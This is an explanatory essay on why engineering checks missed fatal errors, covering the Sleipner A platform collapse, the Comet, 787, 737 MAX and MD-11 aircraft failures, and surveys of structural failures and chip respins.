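
In 1991, the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform broke and sank in a Norwegian fjord because of a mistake that engineers could have found with the drawings and one multiplication. Nobody did that calculation before the base broke.

### How the platform sank

Norwegian Contractors built the base for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. The base was a Condeep, a hollow concrete structure that stands on the seabed under its own weight and holds up a steel deck. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004), a study based on internal reports and interviews with the engineers, describes the project as a fairly modest job for a company that had already delivered eleven Condeeps.

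The base was 110 metres high and consisted of 24 cells, four of which continued upwards as shafts. The outer walls were curved, but the walls between the cells were straight and enclosed small triangular spaces, called tricells, where they met. The 32 tricells had openings at the top, so they filled with seawater once the tops of the cells were submerged. The cell or shaft on the other side of a tricell wall held less water, or none, so the wall had to resist the difference in pressure.

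To fit the deck, the builders let water into the cells until the base is almost submerged, float the deck over it, then pump the water out so that the base rises and lifts the deck. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, explain that when the base is at its lowest, it is about 20 metres deeper than it will be in service, so the pressure on its walls is highest. Designers can't make the walls much thicker, because the base might not float, or might be unstable under tow. The designers of Sleipner A specified outer walls of 490 millimetres instead of 500.

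On 23 August 1991, the builders were lowering the base in a test before fitting the deck. At 05.49 there was a loud bang, followed by two smaller ones. Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into one of the shafts, far more than the pumps could remove, and the base sank about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*. The cells imploded as the base sank, leaving only rubble. Collins and colleagues put the cost of the structure at $180 million and the total loss at about $700 million.

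### Half the true force

The design team had divided the base into 23,000 finite elements. Statoil's investigators found that the calculated shear forces where the wall failed were 53 per cent of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). A shear force tends to slide one slice of a wall past the next. In a wall under even pressure, it is zero in the middle and rises steadily towards each end.

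Part of the error came from an attempt to save weight. Wackers reports that the team found the tricell walls too long for their thickness. The team shortened the span by filling the sharp corners of the tricells with concrete instead of thickening the walls. In the computer model, this change reduced the number of elements across the wall from six to four, and some elements were skewed instead of rectangular.

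The skewing mattered because the team calculated the shear from the stresses inside the elements. NAFEMS shows that in a wall like this, the stress at the centre of a rectangular element gives the correct average shear at that point. With skewed elements similar to those in the Sleipner model, the shear was wrong by about 48 per cent at that point and about 62 per cent too low at the end of the wall.

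*The Loss of the Sleipner A Platform*, a student paper (Barry, 2013), adds that the analysts fitted a parabola to the element values to estimate the shear at the wall's end. This can't be the whole explanation, because correct values would have lain on a straight line, and a parabola fitted to them would have been the same line. But the fit could have magnified errors already in the values.

Another program used these forces to decide how much steel each part needed. Stirrups are steel loops that help concrete resist shear. The calculated shear was so low that the thin wall seemed strong enough without them at the level where it later broke, and the stirrups lower down stopped just short of that level. Engineers at Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, the firm that designed the reinforcement, told Wackers about a proposal to put a minimum amount of steel at every level, whatever the computer results. The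 designers discussed the proposal but rejected it because it would have added cost and weight, and they trusted the software.

### One multiplication

Water pressure rises by about 10 kilonewtons per square metre for each metre of depth. The wall broke under about 65 metres of water, where the pressure is about 650. In the simplified tricell that NAFEMS uses, the wall spans 5 metres between its corners and is 0.55 metres thick. By symmetry, each end carries half the load, so the shear at the end of the wall, for each metre of its height, is

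650 × 5/2 = 1,625 kilonewtons.

Taking 53 per cent of this gives about 860. The real dimensions may have differed a little, but not by enough to explain the gap between the two numbers. Flexible corners could not explain it either, because they change how the wall bends, but its two ends must still carry the whole load between them. The design team could also have got a much more accurate answer from the nodal forces in its own computer run, since these balance the load even on a coarse mesh.

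Correcting the force alone might not have led to a safe wall. The wall had to withstand 70 metres of water, or 105 metres with a safety factor of 1.5, which is a shear force of 2,625 kilonewtons per metre of height. The designers used the 1977 Norwegian concrete code. Collins and colleagues calculate that under the American shear rules that had influenced this code, the wall would fail only at 120 metres, or 3,000 kilonewtons per metre. An engineer who corrected the force and then applied those rules might still have approved the wall without stirrups. The result would have been close, since a resistance factor of 0.85, for example, would lower the 120 metres to 102, below the required 105.

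The hand check would still have shown that the computer analysis was wrong by almost half, which should have made the engineers look at the corner again. Statoil's investigators also concluded that calculating the forces correctly would not have been enough, because the joint between the walls needed a detailed analysis of its own.

### Testing the explanation

Olav Olsen hired Collins and Vecchio, of the University of Toronto, to study the failure. They used a finite-element program that models how reinforced concrete cracks. Its first run predicted that the wall would fail in shear under 62 metres of water, around the ends of a steel bar that crossed the corner. They already knew roughly what the answer should be, but they had little opportunity to tune the model, because its first run came so close.

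Norwegian Contractors also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen*. Barry reports that the results of full-scale tests matched the investigators' conclusions about how the wall failed and at what load.

Published accounts give the depth of the failure as 62, 65 or 67 metres. The first figure is the Toronto prediction, and the other two are estimates of how much water stood above the break. Statoil placed the first break about 32 metres above the bottom of the base, so with 65 metres of water above the break, the bottom was 97 metres down. That fits the other measurements, because the base had about 5 metres further to go to reach 102 metres, which would have left only the top 8 metres of the shafts above water. Nobody could examine the broken wall, and if the break was 2 metres lower, the figure would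 be 67, a 3 per cent difference that doesn't affect the explanation.

### Other causes

Besides errors in the computer analysis, Statoil listed badly designed reinforcement in the corners and the lack of a separate design for the joint. Engineers had known since the 1970s that these corners were vulnerable, because cracks had appeared there in the earlier Statfjord A platform. On later platforms they put bent bars, shaped like bicycle handlebars, across the corners to stop cracks from spreading. For Sleipner A, Norwegian Contractors asked to use T-headed bars, which are straight with a steel plate at each end. These were easier to place, and the company had some left over from another project.

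The bars were about a metre long, and the crack went round their ends. Collins and colleagues calculate that the wall could have withstood about 20 metres more water if the bars had been half a metre longer or the stirrups had continued further up. Either change would probably have saved the platform that morning, but the wall would still have failed at about 85 metres of water, well short of the required 105.

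Selby, Vecchio and Collins (1997), in *The Failure of an Offshore Platform*, also blame the concrete code, and call the American rules "very unconservative". Compression along a wall helps it to resist shear, and they argue that the rules greatly overestimated this effect. This error compounded the one in the computer analysis. If the rules predicted failure at 120 metres and the computer analysis gave only 53 per cent of the shear, the wall would have seemed able to withstand a depth of about 120/0.53, or 226 metres. The firm that hired the Toronto researchers had an interest in blaming the code, but the wall did break at little more than half the depth that the rules predicted.

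Zdeněk Bažant, a specialist in how concrete fractures, emphasises the size effect. A large concrete member breaks at a lower average stress than a small one of the same shape, because a growing crack releases more stored energy from the material around it. Rules based on small laboratory beams can therefore overestimate the strength of a thick wall. Bažant estimates that the size effect reduced the wall's shear strength by about 40 per cent. Reducing the code's 120 metres by the same proportion gives 72 metres, which would account for most of the discrepancy and leave little to attribute to compression. The failure of one wall isn't enough to show which explanation is right. That would take tests on walls of different thicknesses, under different amounts of compression.

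Wackers draws attention to the holes in the tops of the tricells. On the earlier Gullfaks platforms, the tricells had closed tops with pipes, so the builders could control the water pressure inside. The designers of Sleipner A left holes 50 centimetres wide instead. These exposed the walls to the full pressure of the sea and let water keep flowing in after a wall cracked. With closed tops the platform might have stayed afloat, although Wackers doesn't claim it would have.

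### Found quickly, missed for years

Norwegian Contractors was also building the Draugen platform for Shell. According to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, company representatives went to Shell's offices on the day of the sinking and said that the tricells were probably too weak and that Draugen had the same error. Wackers describes a slower search, in which the company's investigators considered every possible leak until a senior engineer saw the shape of the tricells and recognised the problem. Statoil looked at 24 other possible causes and announced its conclusion in October. By any of these accounts, investigators found the mistake within about two months, after it had gone unnoticed through more than two years of design and construction.

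They had a much easier task than the designers because they knew that something had broken, which shaft had flooded and how deep the base had been. The designers had to check several thousand places under several hundred combinations of loads. This was too much to do by hand, so the software selected critical places for engineers to check manually. The software relied on the same faulty shear forces, so it left out the ends of the tricell walls. The manual checks were therefore not independent of the calculation they were meant to verify.

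Reviewers came close to finding the problem. Olav Olsen raised the skewed elements at a meeting in October 1988, and Veritec, an outside reviewer, was concerned about long, narrow ones. Two consultants then went through all the skewed elements and recommended correcting some, but the team left those in the tricells unchanged. Their angles were off by 13 and 26 degrees, and according to the team's handbook, results were generally good up to 45 degrees. Checking whether the calculated shear balanced the water pressure would have been quicker and more useful than checking whether the elements had an acceptable shape.

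Wackers concludes from this history that there was "no error" before the accident. The engineers broke no clear rule, each change seemed sensible, and the mistakes became obvious only to people who knew that the platform had sunk. This is a good argument against calling the designers careless. But the shear force was already wrong when the computer calculated it, and a check at the time could have shown this without hindsight.

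The project also had formal quality assurance. To save money, Statoil had reduced its own design reviews, and Veritec examined only the documents Statoil selected. SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigation, found that the quality assurance requirements were normal for the industry but that the companies had not carried them out adequately. Collins and colleagues note that these expensive procedures missed the errors.

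An easy and decisive check of the shear force was therefore available, but that didn't mean anyone would do it. One accident isn't enough to tell how often such checks are missed, because analyses with similar mistakes may have passed unnoticed in structures with more strength to spare. People could find the error once they had a reason to look. Shell stopped work on the Draugen base and ordered independent analyses, which took about three months and agreed with Norwegian Contractors' tests.

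### The lessons SINTEF drew

Ivar Holand (1997), in *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident*, set out four lessons for SINTEF:

- teach engineers the basics of structural mechanics more thoroughly
- coordinate the preliminary design better with the finite-element analysis
- calculate forces from computer results by more robust methods
- have commercial software warn users automatically about possible errors

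The first three address what went wrong fairly directly. An engineer with a good grasp of mechanics would expect half the load at each end of the wall, and simple preliminary calculations give figures to compare with the computer's. A more robust method could use the nodal forces instead of the stresses inside skewed elements. Automatic warnings would help only if they tested the right thing. NASTRAN, the program the team used, already rejected very distorted elements. A warning set at the handbook's limit of 45 degrees would not have appeared for the tricells, but a warning that the shear did not balance the load would have.

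Engineers applied the first lesson by designing the replacement base by hand, using methods from the first Condeeps of the 1970s. Correcting the software would have taken too long, with lost gas production worth perhaps $1 million a day. By the time new computer results arrived, they had finished the design and built most of the structure. They used much more reinforcement, and Barry reports that the new tricell joints were 70 per cent stronger in tests. The original wall failed at 65 metres, so this would raise the limit to about 110 metres, just above the 105 it should have withstood.

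## Certified aircraft that failed

The base of Sleipner A broke before anyone had accepted it for service. Regulators had already certified the de Havilland Comet, the Boeing 787, the Boeing 737 MAX and the MD-11 when they failed, so each had passed every check required at the time. In each case, investigators later found that at least one assumption behind those checks was false.

### The Comet's test fuselage

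The Comet, the first jet airliner, entered service in 1952. It cruised much higher than propeller airliners, where the air is thinner, so its cabin pressure pushed harder on the fuselage. Each flight stretched the metal skin and then let it relax. In January 1954 a Comet broke up in the air near the Italian island of Elba. The airline grounded its Comets, made dozens of modifications to deal with fire and other suspected causes, and resumed flights in March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples. The two accidents killed 56 people.

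De Havilland had checked the cabin's strength by raising the pressure in a section of fuselage to about twice the working level. Engineers at the time generally believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue at normal pressure. In 1953, when the Comet was already carrying passengers, the company tested for fatigue by pressurising a section again and again. The section withstood many times more pressurisations than either of the lost aircraft had. But the same section had already been through the strength test, and the high pressure had made it more resistant to fatigue.

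To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the metal at the corner of a window starts to stretch permanently at 300 newtons per square millimetre, and the working pressure produces a stress of 250 there. Doubling the pressure would produce 500 if the metal stayed elastic, but instead the corner stretches permanently and its stress stays near 300. When the pressure comes off, the stress falls by 500, to −200, because the surrounding metal has kept its shape and now squeezes the stretched corner. Each normal pressurisation then takes the corner from −200 to 50, instead of from 0 to 250 as in an aircraft that never had the overpressure. Cracks grow mainly while the metal is in tension, so the corner in the test section would last much longer. Comets in service had little of this protection because their pressure test had been much milder.

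Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough then took a Comet out of service, put its fuselage in a tank and repeatedly pumped water into the cabin. They used water because it barely compresses, so a cabin full of it would split without exploding and destroying the evidence. The fuselage failed at the corner of a window after far fewer cycles than de Havilland's section had withstood. Wreckage recovered from the sea near Elba also showed fatigue, at an opening in the cabin roof.

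De Havilland gave later Comets thicker skin and redesigned windows, and manufacturers learned to use separate specimens for strength and fatigue tests. De Havilland could have tested a second fuselage section in 1953 using existing science, but it had no reason to doubt the results from the first. Engineers knew that repeated loads weaken metal, but the company had underestimated the stress at the window corners. The public inquiry accepted that it had followed the good practice of its day.

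### A battery failure once in 10 million hours

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within nine days. One caught fire in a Japan Airlines aircraft parked in Boston, and the other forced an All Nippon Airways flight to make an emergency landing. The FAA grounded all US-registered 787s.

Boeing had estimated that a battery cell would vent, or release its hot contents through a safety opening, about once in 10 million flight hours, according to the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014). Cells vented in both incidents, and the whole fleet had by then flown less than 52,000 hours.

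At the predicted rate, the expected number of such events in 52,000 hours is 0.0052. If they happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of two or more is about

0.0052²/2 ≈ 0.0000135,

or 1 in 74,000. Two events are too few to measure the true rate, but they are enough to reject the prediction. Even at the bottom of the 95 per cent range, the rate would be about one in 215,000 hours, which is more than 40 times as high as Boeing estimated.

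In Boston, a short circuit in one of the battery's eight cells made that cell heat up uncontrollably, and the heat spread to the other seven. Boeing's certification tests and analysis had not led anyone to expect this. GS Yuasa, which made the battery, had tested a version that differed from the final design, and had not tested it under the most severe conditions it could meet in service. Boeing's analysis had also left out the possibility that a short circuit in one cell could make the others overheat. In the probable cause that FlightGlobal quotes, the NTSB blames Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this flaw.

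The investigators also found that welding at the factory produced loose debris, and that the final inspection could not reliably detect debris or wrinkles in the cells' tightly wound metal foils. The NTSB had 40 cells from five unburned batteries scanned, and every cell had wrinkled or separated windings. But laboratories found almost nothing abnormal when they tested the same 40 cells for signs of a developing short circuit. The wrinkles may have been harmless in most cells, or the tests may have come too early, since a flaw of this kind can stay hidden and grow slowly.

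A later experiment shows how a battery test can miss the problem. The laboratory TIAX made coin-sized cells from samples of the battery's materials and charged them under harsh conditions. It saw no deposits of lithium metal, which can cause short circuits. But when TIAX and another laboratory took full-sized cells apart, both found places in the windings where such deposits could form. The coin-sized cells had the same chemistry but didn't reproduce the effects of winding the foils into a cell.

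Boeing changed the battery to limit the spread of heat between cells, put it in a stainless steel enclosure, and added a duct to carry smoke out of the aircraft. The enclosure and duct are a better safeguard than a revised failure rate would have been, because they protect the aircraft whatever starts the fire. That mattered because the burnt cells held limited evidence of the cause. TIAX could not tell from the most damaged winding whether a short circuit had begun there.

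During certification, engineers could have done a better check by short-circuiting one cell in a battery of the final design, under the hottest and most demanding conditions it might meet, and watching what happened to the others. The danger was already known, since the FAA had imposed nine special requirements on the 787's lithium-ion batteries.

### The 737 MAX and the four-second pilot

The 737 MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those on earlier 737s. When the nose is high, the engines tend to push it higher, so Boeing added a flight-control function called MCAS, which tilted the horizontal part of the tail to bring the nose down. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed soon after take-off, killing 346 people in all.

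In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed and could tilt the tail by no more than 0.6 degrees at a time. It needed two signals, one from a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and one showing that the aircraft was in a hard manoeuvre. Boeing found during flight tests that the aircraft needed similar help at low speed, so it raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the second signal, because an aircraft can approach a stall without manoeuvring hard. One faulty angle sensor could now trigger MCAS, although the aircraft had two of them. MCAS could also act again a few seconds after the pilots had corrected it.

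The limit of one failure in a billion flight hours applies only to failures that engineers rate as catastrophic. The limit is about one in 10 million for a less serious "hazardous" failure and one in 100,000 for a "major" one. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major, which allowed the function to depend on one sensor. In an illustrative fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, a failure that happened as often as this rating permits would occur 12 times a year, and the fleet would be safe only if the pilots coped every time.

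Boeing expected pilots to recognise that the tail was moving by itself and start to respond within about four seconds, using a standard procedure. In 2019 the NTSB pointed out that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail without simulating the sensor failure that would cause the movement. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the crews had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. The Lion Air pilots also did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual.

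Evidence that the assumption was risky existed before certification. A US House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit to help. This showed that pilots could handle the failure, but the rating required them to do so reliably.

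Boeing's engineers reconsidered the rating after enlarging MCAS but kept it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators and safety experts, found that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that were not in touch with one another. Each group could therefore judge the part it knew about without anyone checking the whole system. Some certification documents still described the weaker version, and the FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the manual did not know it had become more powerful, although people at Boeing did.

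After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to such a failure, and Boeing began to change the software. The House committee found that the FAA had also estimated that, without a correction, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once each time the nose rises too far, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls. The FAA also requires pilots to train in a simulator for an MCAS failure. A 2020 law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA more about such systems and calls for a review of how the FAA judges pilots' reactions. Boeing could have checked MCAS much better with equipment it already had, by simulating the failure of one sensor, with every resulting alarm, and observing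 what ordinary airline pilots did.

### An engine mount that had failed before

On 4 November 2025, the left engine of UPS Flight 2976 tore away from the wing during takeoff from Louisville, Kentucky. The aircraft, an MD-11 freighter, climbed to only about 30 feet and crashed just beyond the airport, killing the three pilots and 12 people on the ground. In May 2026 the NTSB (2026) said it hoped to publish its final report and the probable cause within a year, but the evidence it has released already explains much of what happened to the engine mount.

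The engine hung from a structure called a pylon. At the back, two side-by-side metal lugs connected the pylon to the wing, with a bolt through a steel ball that sat inside a steel ring called a race. The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* reports that fatigue cracks had started all the way round a groove on the inside of the race. The cracks covered about 75 per cent of the broken surface, and the rest had fractured under load. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes fatigue cracks in both lugs as well.

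Boeing had concluded that a broken race would not endanger the aircraft. Aviation Week's *UPS Accident Probe Finds Trail Of Missed Clues* (2026) reports the reasoning, which emerged at an NTSB hearing. Boeing's analysis found "practically no growth" in a lug crack, and Boeing expected that if one lug did fail, the other would hold. A second lug is a sensible backup, but only if it is still sound when the first one breaks. A broken race changed the load on both lugs, so it could damage both, just as a fire could disable three control channels whose wiring ran side by side.

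These bearings had ten known failures before the crash. In the first, in 2002, the race broke in half and the front lug bent. In September 2007, mechanics found a broken race and a cracked lug on an aircraft that had made 6,058 flights. Boeing told the FAA about the broken race, but Melanie Violette, an FAA adviser, testified that the crack in the lug never came up in the agency's process for monitoring aircraft in service. She thought the FAA might well have reached a different decision if the crack had come up.

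The engine stayed on in all ten cases, but this was only weak evidence for Boeing's analysis. Even if each broken bearing had a 26 per cent chance of making an engine come off, and the cases were independent, there would be a 5 per cent chance that no engine came off in ten cases. The bent and cracked lugs were better evidence of the risk, because they showed that damage to the bearing could spread to the parts that held the engine.

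Boeing designed a new bearing without the groove and recommended it to airlines in a 2008 service letter, a type of notice used mostly for routine information. In a 2011 update, Boeing described four failures on three aircraft and repeated that they did not threaten safety. Neither letter mentioned damage to the lugs. Airlines could still fit the old bearing as a replacement, and UPS decided that no further action was needed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), former crash investigator Jeff Guzzetti said that McDonnell Douglas had called failure of the race a "safety of flight condition" in a 1980 bulletin. McDonnell Douglas designed the MD-11, and Boeing bought the company in 1997.

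Boeing also relied on inspections. It told the FAA that mechanics made a general visual check every 60 months and a closer check at the same interval, staggered so that someone would look at the mount every 30 months. UPS used a 72-month interval, and mechanics had last done both checks on this aircraft on the same day in October 2021, so neither was due again for six years. Mechanics greased the pylon bearings 17 days before the crash, but the preliminary report lists this as a lubrication task, separate from the inspections.

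A visual check could find the problem only at a late stage. Mechanics following the manual would check whether the race stuck out beyond the lugs, which happens after the race has broken right through and the pieces have moved. They could not see a crack still growing inside the groove. Funk (2026), in *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew*, reports that problems are hard to spot without removing the engine.

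The MD-11's maintenance rules originally required a special inspection of the lugs after 19,900 flights. In 2014 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the limit to 29,260 so that airlines could combine the inspection with other major work, and the FAA agreed. The aircraft that crashed had made 21,043 flights, so under the original rule mechanics would have had to examine its lugs more than 1,100 flights earlier. They might have found the broken race or the cracks, though nobody can be sure how much damage there was by then.

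Boeing supported the later inspection date with a calculation of how long the lugs would resist fatigue. But it had known since 2007 that a lug had cracked at 6,058 flights, less than a third of the number originally set for the inspection. Evidently, a broken bearing could start a crack in a lug much earlier than Boeing had calculated.

The companies disagree about who should have done more. Funk reports that UPS blames Boeing for saying the failure would not jeopardise flight, and for adding a better inspection to the maintenance manual but not to the schedule that would have made it compulsory. The contractor that maintained the aircraft says UPS asked it to check for corrosion but not for failed bearings. Boeing had told airlines in the same letter that a change to the bearing inspection was warranted and that the existing inspections were sufficient. Officials from Boeing and the FAA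 admitted at the hearing that they had misunderstood the risk.

After the crash, UPS inspected its 26 MD-11s and found broken races on three of them, Aviation Week reports. A single inspection of the fleet before November 2025 would probably have revealed a widespread problem. UPS has since retired its MD-11s. The FAA let other airlines fly theirs again in May 2026, with new bearings that they must replace every 4,000 flights.

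### What kind of error was it?

The four cases include five kinds of error, and most of the aircraft suffered from more than one.

| Aircraft | What the check assumed | Kind of error | Was a better check available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comet | The test section would tire like a fuselage in service | Unrepresentative test | Yes, a fatigue test on a fresh section, but engineers did not see the need |
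| 787 | A cell would rarely vent, and a short circuit would stay in one cell | Unrepresentative test; wrong failure rate | Yes, short-circuiting a cell in the final battery under the worst conditions |
| 737 MAX | Pilots would quickly recognise and stop an unwanted movement of the tail | Wrong model of people; change after assessment; warning not acted on | Yes, a simulator test with a failed sensor and all its alarms |
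| MD-11 | One lug would hold if the other failed, and mechanics would see a broken bearing in time | Warning not acted on; wrong failure rate for the lugs | Yes, inspecting the lugs wherever a bearing had failed, and then the rest of the fleet |

A wrong failure rate is usually a consequence of some other mistake. Boeing's rate for the 787 battery was too low at least partly because its analysis left out a way for the battery to fail. The error about pilots is different because wrong assumptions about how people react can make even a correct failure rate look acceptable. If Boeing had known exactly how often the MAX's sensor would fail, the aircraft would still have been unsafe as long as pilots reacted too slowly.

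Missing knowledge adequately explains only part of the Comet case. Engineers could have checked the other three aircraft better with methods they already had. Sometimes somebody knew the crucial fact, such as the cracked lug in 2007 or the test pilot's slow response in 2012, but the people making the decision either did not hear about it or were not persuaded by it.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

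These judgements are easier to make after the crash, when anyone reading the MD-11 reports already knows which part to search for. According to Aviation Week, Boeing sends the FAA about 4,000 safety reports a year, and only 50 to 100 of them lead to airworthiness directives. Seven reports about a bearing, spread over many years, could easily have looked unimportant among thousands of others.

But this is a weaker excuse than it seems. Boeing had picked out the 2007 failure, and its safety board discussed it but reached the wrong conclusion. Even without foreseeing the crash, a board member could have asked why one lug would hold when a broken bearing had already cracked the other. The 2002 decision is harder to judge because Boeing no longer has its analysis of that failure, so nobody can tell whether its engineers had good reasons.

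A fair standard is whether somebody with only the information available at the time had a cheap way to find the fault. The simulator test for the MAX easily meets it, because Boeing was already running such tests and needed only to make them more realistic. The second Comet section is more doubtful. Testing it would have been cheap compared with the aircraft programme, but so would many other tests that nobody thought necessary, and de Havilland could not have done them all.

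The four cases are also a biased sample, because all are famous failures and investigators look for false assumptions only after something has gone wrong. Other aircraft may fly safely for decades although their approval depended on an equally unusual test specimen or an equally optimistic guess about pilots. The sample also excludes errors that checks caught in time, such as the weakness in the A380's wing. The cases are good evidence of how certification can fail, but they cannot show how often it does, or whether unrepresentative tests are a more common cause than ignored warnings.

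These cases also cannot show how much of aviation's safety comes from certification. The sociologist John Downer argues that long experience with similar designs matters more than tests and calculations done before an aircraft enters service. The Comet, the 787's battery and MCAS fit this view, because each was new in an important way. The MD-11 is an exception, because it had been flying for more than thirty years.

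## What accident records and industry surveys show

Accident rates take into account the flights that landed safely, which a list of crashes leaves out. Buildings and chips have no comparable record, but surveys of failed structures and of chip projects give some idea of which mistakes engineers miss.

### Fifty years of safer flying

Arnold Barnett, a professor at MIT, estimates a passenger's risk of dying each time they board an airliner. His figures below for the earliest and latest periods come from MIT News, and those in between come from an Agence France-Presse report that MIT News summarised.

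| Period | Passenger boardings for each death |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million |

The risk has roughly halved every decade, and in the latest period it was about a thirty-ninth of what it was in the first.

Single years are much less informative. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) reports that 12 people died in 2017 and 473 in 2018, which is why Barnett prefers to compare decades. In July 2026, ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, announced that fatal accidents had fallen from 10 in 2024 to 4 in 2025. But if the risk was the same in both years, so that each of the 14 accidents was equally likely to fall in either, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18 per cent of the time.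 IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, uses different definitions and counted a rise, from seven fatal accidents to eight. Deaths rose in both counts, largely because of one crash that killed 260 people.

IATA also finds an improvement over longer periods, from one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 to one for every 5.6 million in 2021–2025.

### How much of the record belongs to the design?

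Assuming, for illustration, that an average flight lasts two hours, one fatal accident in 5.6 million flights is about one in 11 million hours. Regulators allow about one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours across all of an aircraft's systems. The accident rate from all causes, including pilots and weather, is about as low as the allowance for systems alone. This is good evidence that the fleet as a whole meets the allowance, but it doesn't confirm that each particular failure meets the much stricter limit of one in a billion hours.

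The same figures also show that accident rates depend heavily on factors other than design. IATA's five-year average for jets is 5.37 accidents per million flights for African airlines, 1.16 for European airlines and 0.14 for North Asian airlines. Airlines in all three regions fly Boeing and Airbus models with the same type certificates. Fleets differ in age, and North Asia has only about one accident a year, but a nearly 40-fold gap must come mostly from differences in crews, maintenance, airports and air traffic control. In 2025, airlines that had passed IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights, and the others had 2.55. Careful airlines may be more willing to take the audit, so this difference doesn't measure the audit's effect, and IATA has an interest in promoting it.

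Accident records don't reliably separate design faults from operating errors. A design fault adds nothing to the accident rate if the crew copes, as one did with a failed sensor on the Lion Air 737 MAX the day before it crashed, and if the crew doesn't cope, the accident may be recorded as pilot error. ICAO attributes nearly a third of the 2025 fatal accidents in its high-risk categories to loss of control in flight, while IATA reports no such accidents that year. Full investigation reports are often unavailable. IATA found that states had completed only 63 per cent of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023, and only 19 per cent in Africa.

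Designers' mistakes cause at most one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights, which is the rate for all causes combined, as long as airlines keep flying and maintaining their aircraft as they do now.

### Why buildings fall down

Deaths from structural failure are also rare. Melchers (1995), in *Human Errors and Structural Reliability*, says the industry has an excellent safety record, and Lawrence (2023), in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, credits building codes with practically eliminating collapses in most developed countries. Lawrence, a director at the engineering firm Arup, also thinks design errors are increasing, based on confidential reports and legal claims. These reports and claims are weaker evidence, because engineers may have become more willing to report mistakes and clients more willing to sue.

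The best-known survey of causes, published by Matousek and Schneider of ETH Zurich in 1976, covered 800 construction failures. *Errors in Structural Engineering*, a 1988 review that draws on the survey, attributes most structural failures to human error. This fits the reliability calculations behind building codes, which allow for weak steel and heavy snow but not for gross mistakes. If codes set those allowances well, mistakes should cause most of the remaining failures.

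In a later study of Irish failures, contractors caused about 60 per cent and designers about 40 per cent, although designers' errors caused the three potentially most serious ones. All the failures were of known types that existing theory could explain, so the Tacoma Narrows collapse is a poor guide to ordinary buildings.

*Checking Models in Structural Design* (1989) states that adequate checking would have prevented many of the failures that began in design. But a survey of failures can't measure how well reviews work, because it omits the errors that reviewers caught. Suppose 1,000 designs each contain a dangerous error, reviewers catch 900 of the errors, and the other 100 buildings fail. Investigators then decide that a competent reviewer could have spotted 80 of the 100 missed errors. The survey would show that 80 per cent of the failures were preventable, and someone who read only the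 survey might conclude that reviews hardly work, even though they caught 90 per cent of the errors.

It is also easier to say that a check could have caught an error after the failure has happened. Several reviewers can miss even an easily found error if they are looking at something else. In 1981, two walkways fell in the atrium of a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. A change to the rods that held them up had doubled the load on some connections. As at Sleipner, a reviewer could have found the problem with a simple calculation. Part of the atrium roof had already collapsed during construction, but *CROSS-UK highlights collapse risks across a structure’s full life*, in International Fire and Safety Journal, reports that two independent rechecks of the atrium missed the problem with the walkways.

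### Chips that need a second attempt

Chip designers learn much sooner whether their checks missed something. A factory makes the first version of a chip, and if it isn't good enough for production, the designers correct the design and pay for another version, called a respin.

Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, has commissioned surveys from Wilson Research Group since 2007 on how often projects succeed with their first chips. According to Siemens EDA, the share was roughly 30 per cent for about twenty years but 24 per cent in 2022. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports 14.4 per cent for 2024 and 5 per cent for 2026.

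The latest survey had 604 participants, of whom 320 worked on the kinds of chip these percentages describe. In a sample of 320, chance would typically move a figure of 5 per cent by no more than about 2.4 points either way, so chance alone can't explain the fall from 14.4 per cent, but a change in who answered might. Siemens EDA notes particularly strong participation from people working on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right. The survey also counts engineers, not projects, so several responses may describe the same project.

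Comparisons with the years before 2024 are even less reliable. *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, also from Siemens EDA, says that the 2024 survey stopped recruiting from industry lists and instead used a company that supplies qualified participants. But Siemens EDA's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) says that the 2024 sample did come from industry lists. The long-term trend depends partly on which account is right.

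Siemens EDA also has a commercial reason to publicise a crisis in verification. *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*, written by the survey's author, links the survey results to a Siemens product. However, the company left its own customer list out of the 2024 sample, and it says that the 2026 data don't establish why the success rate fell.

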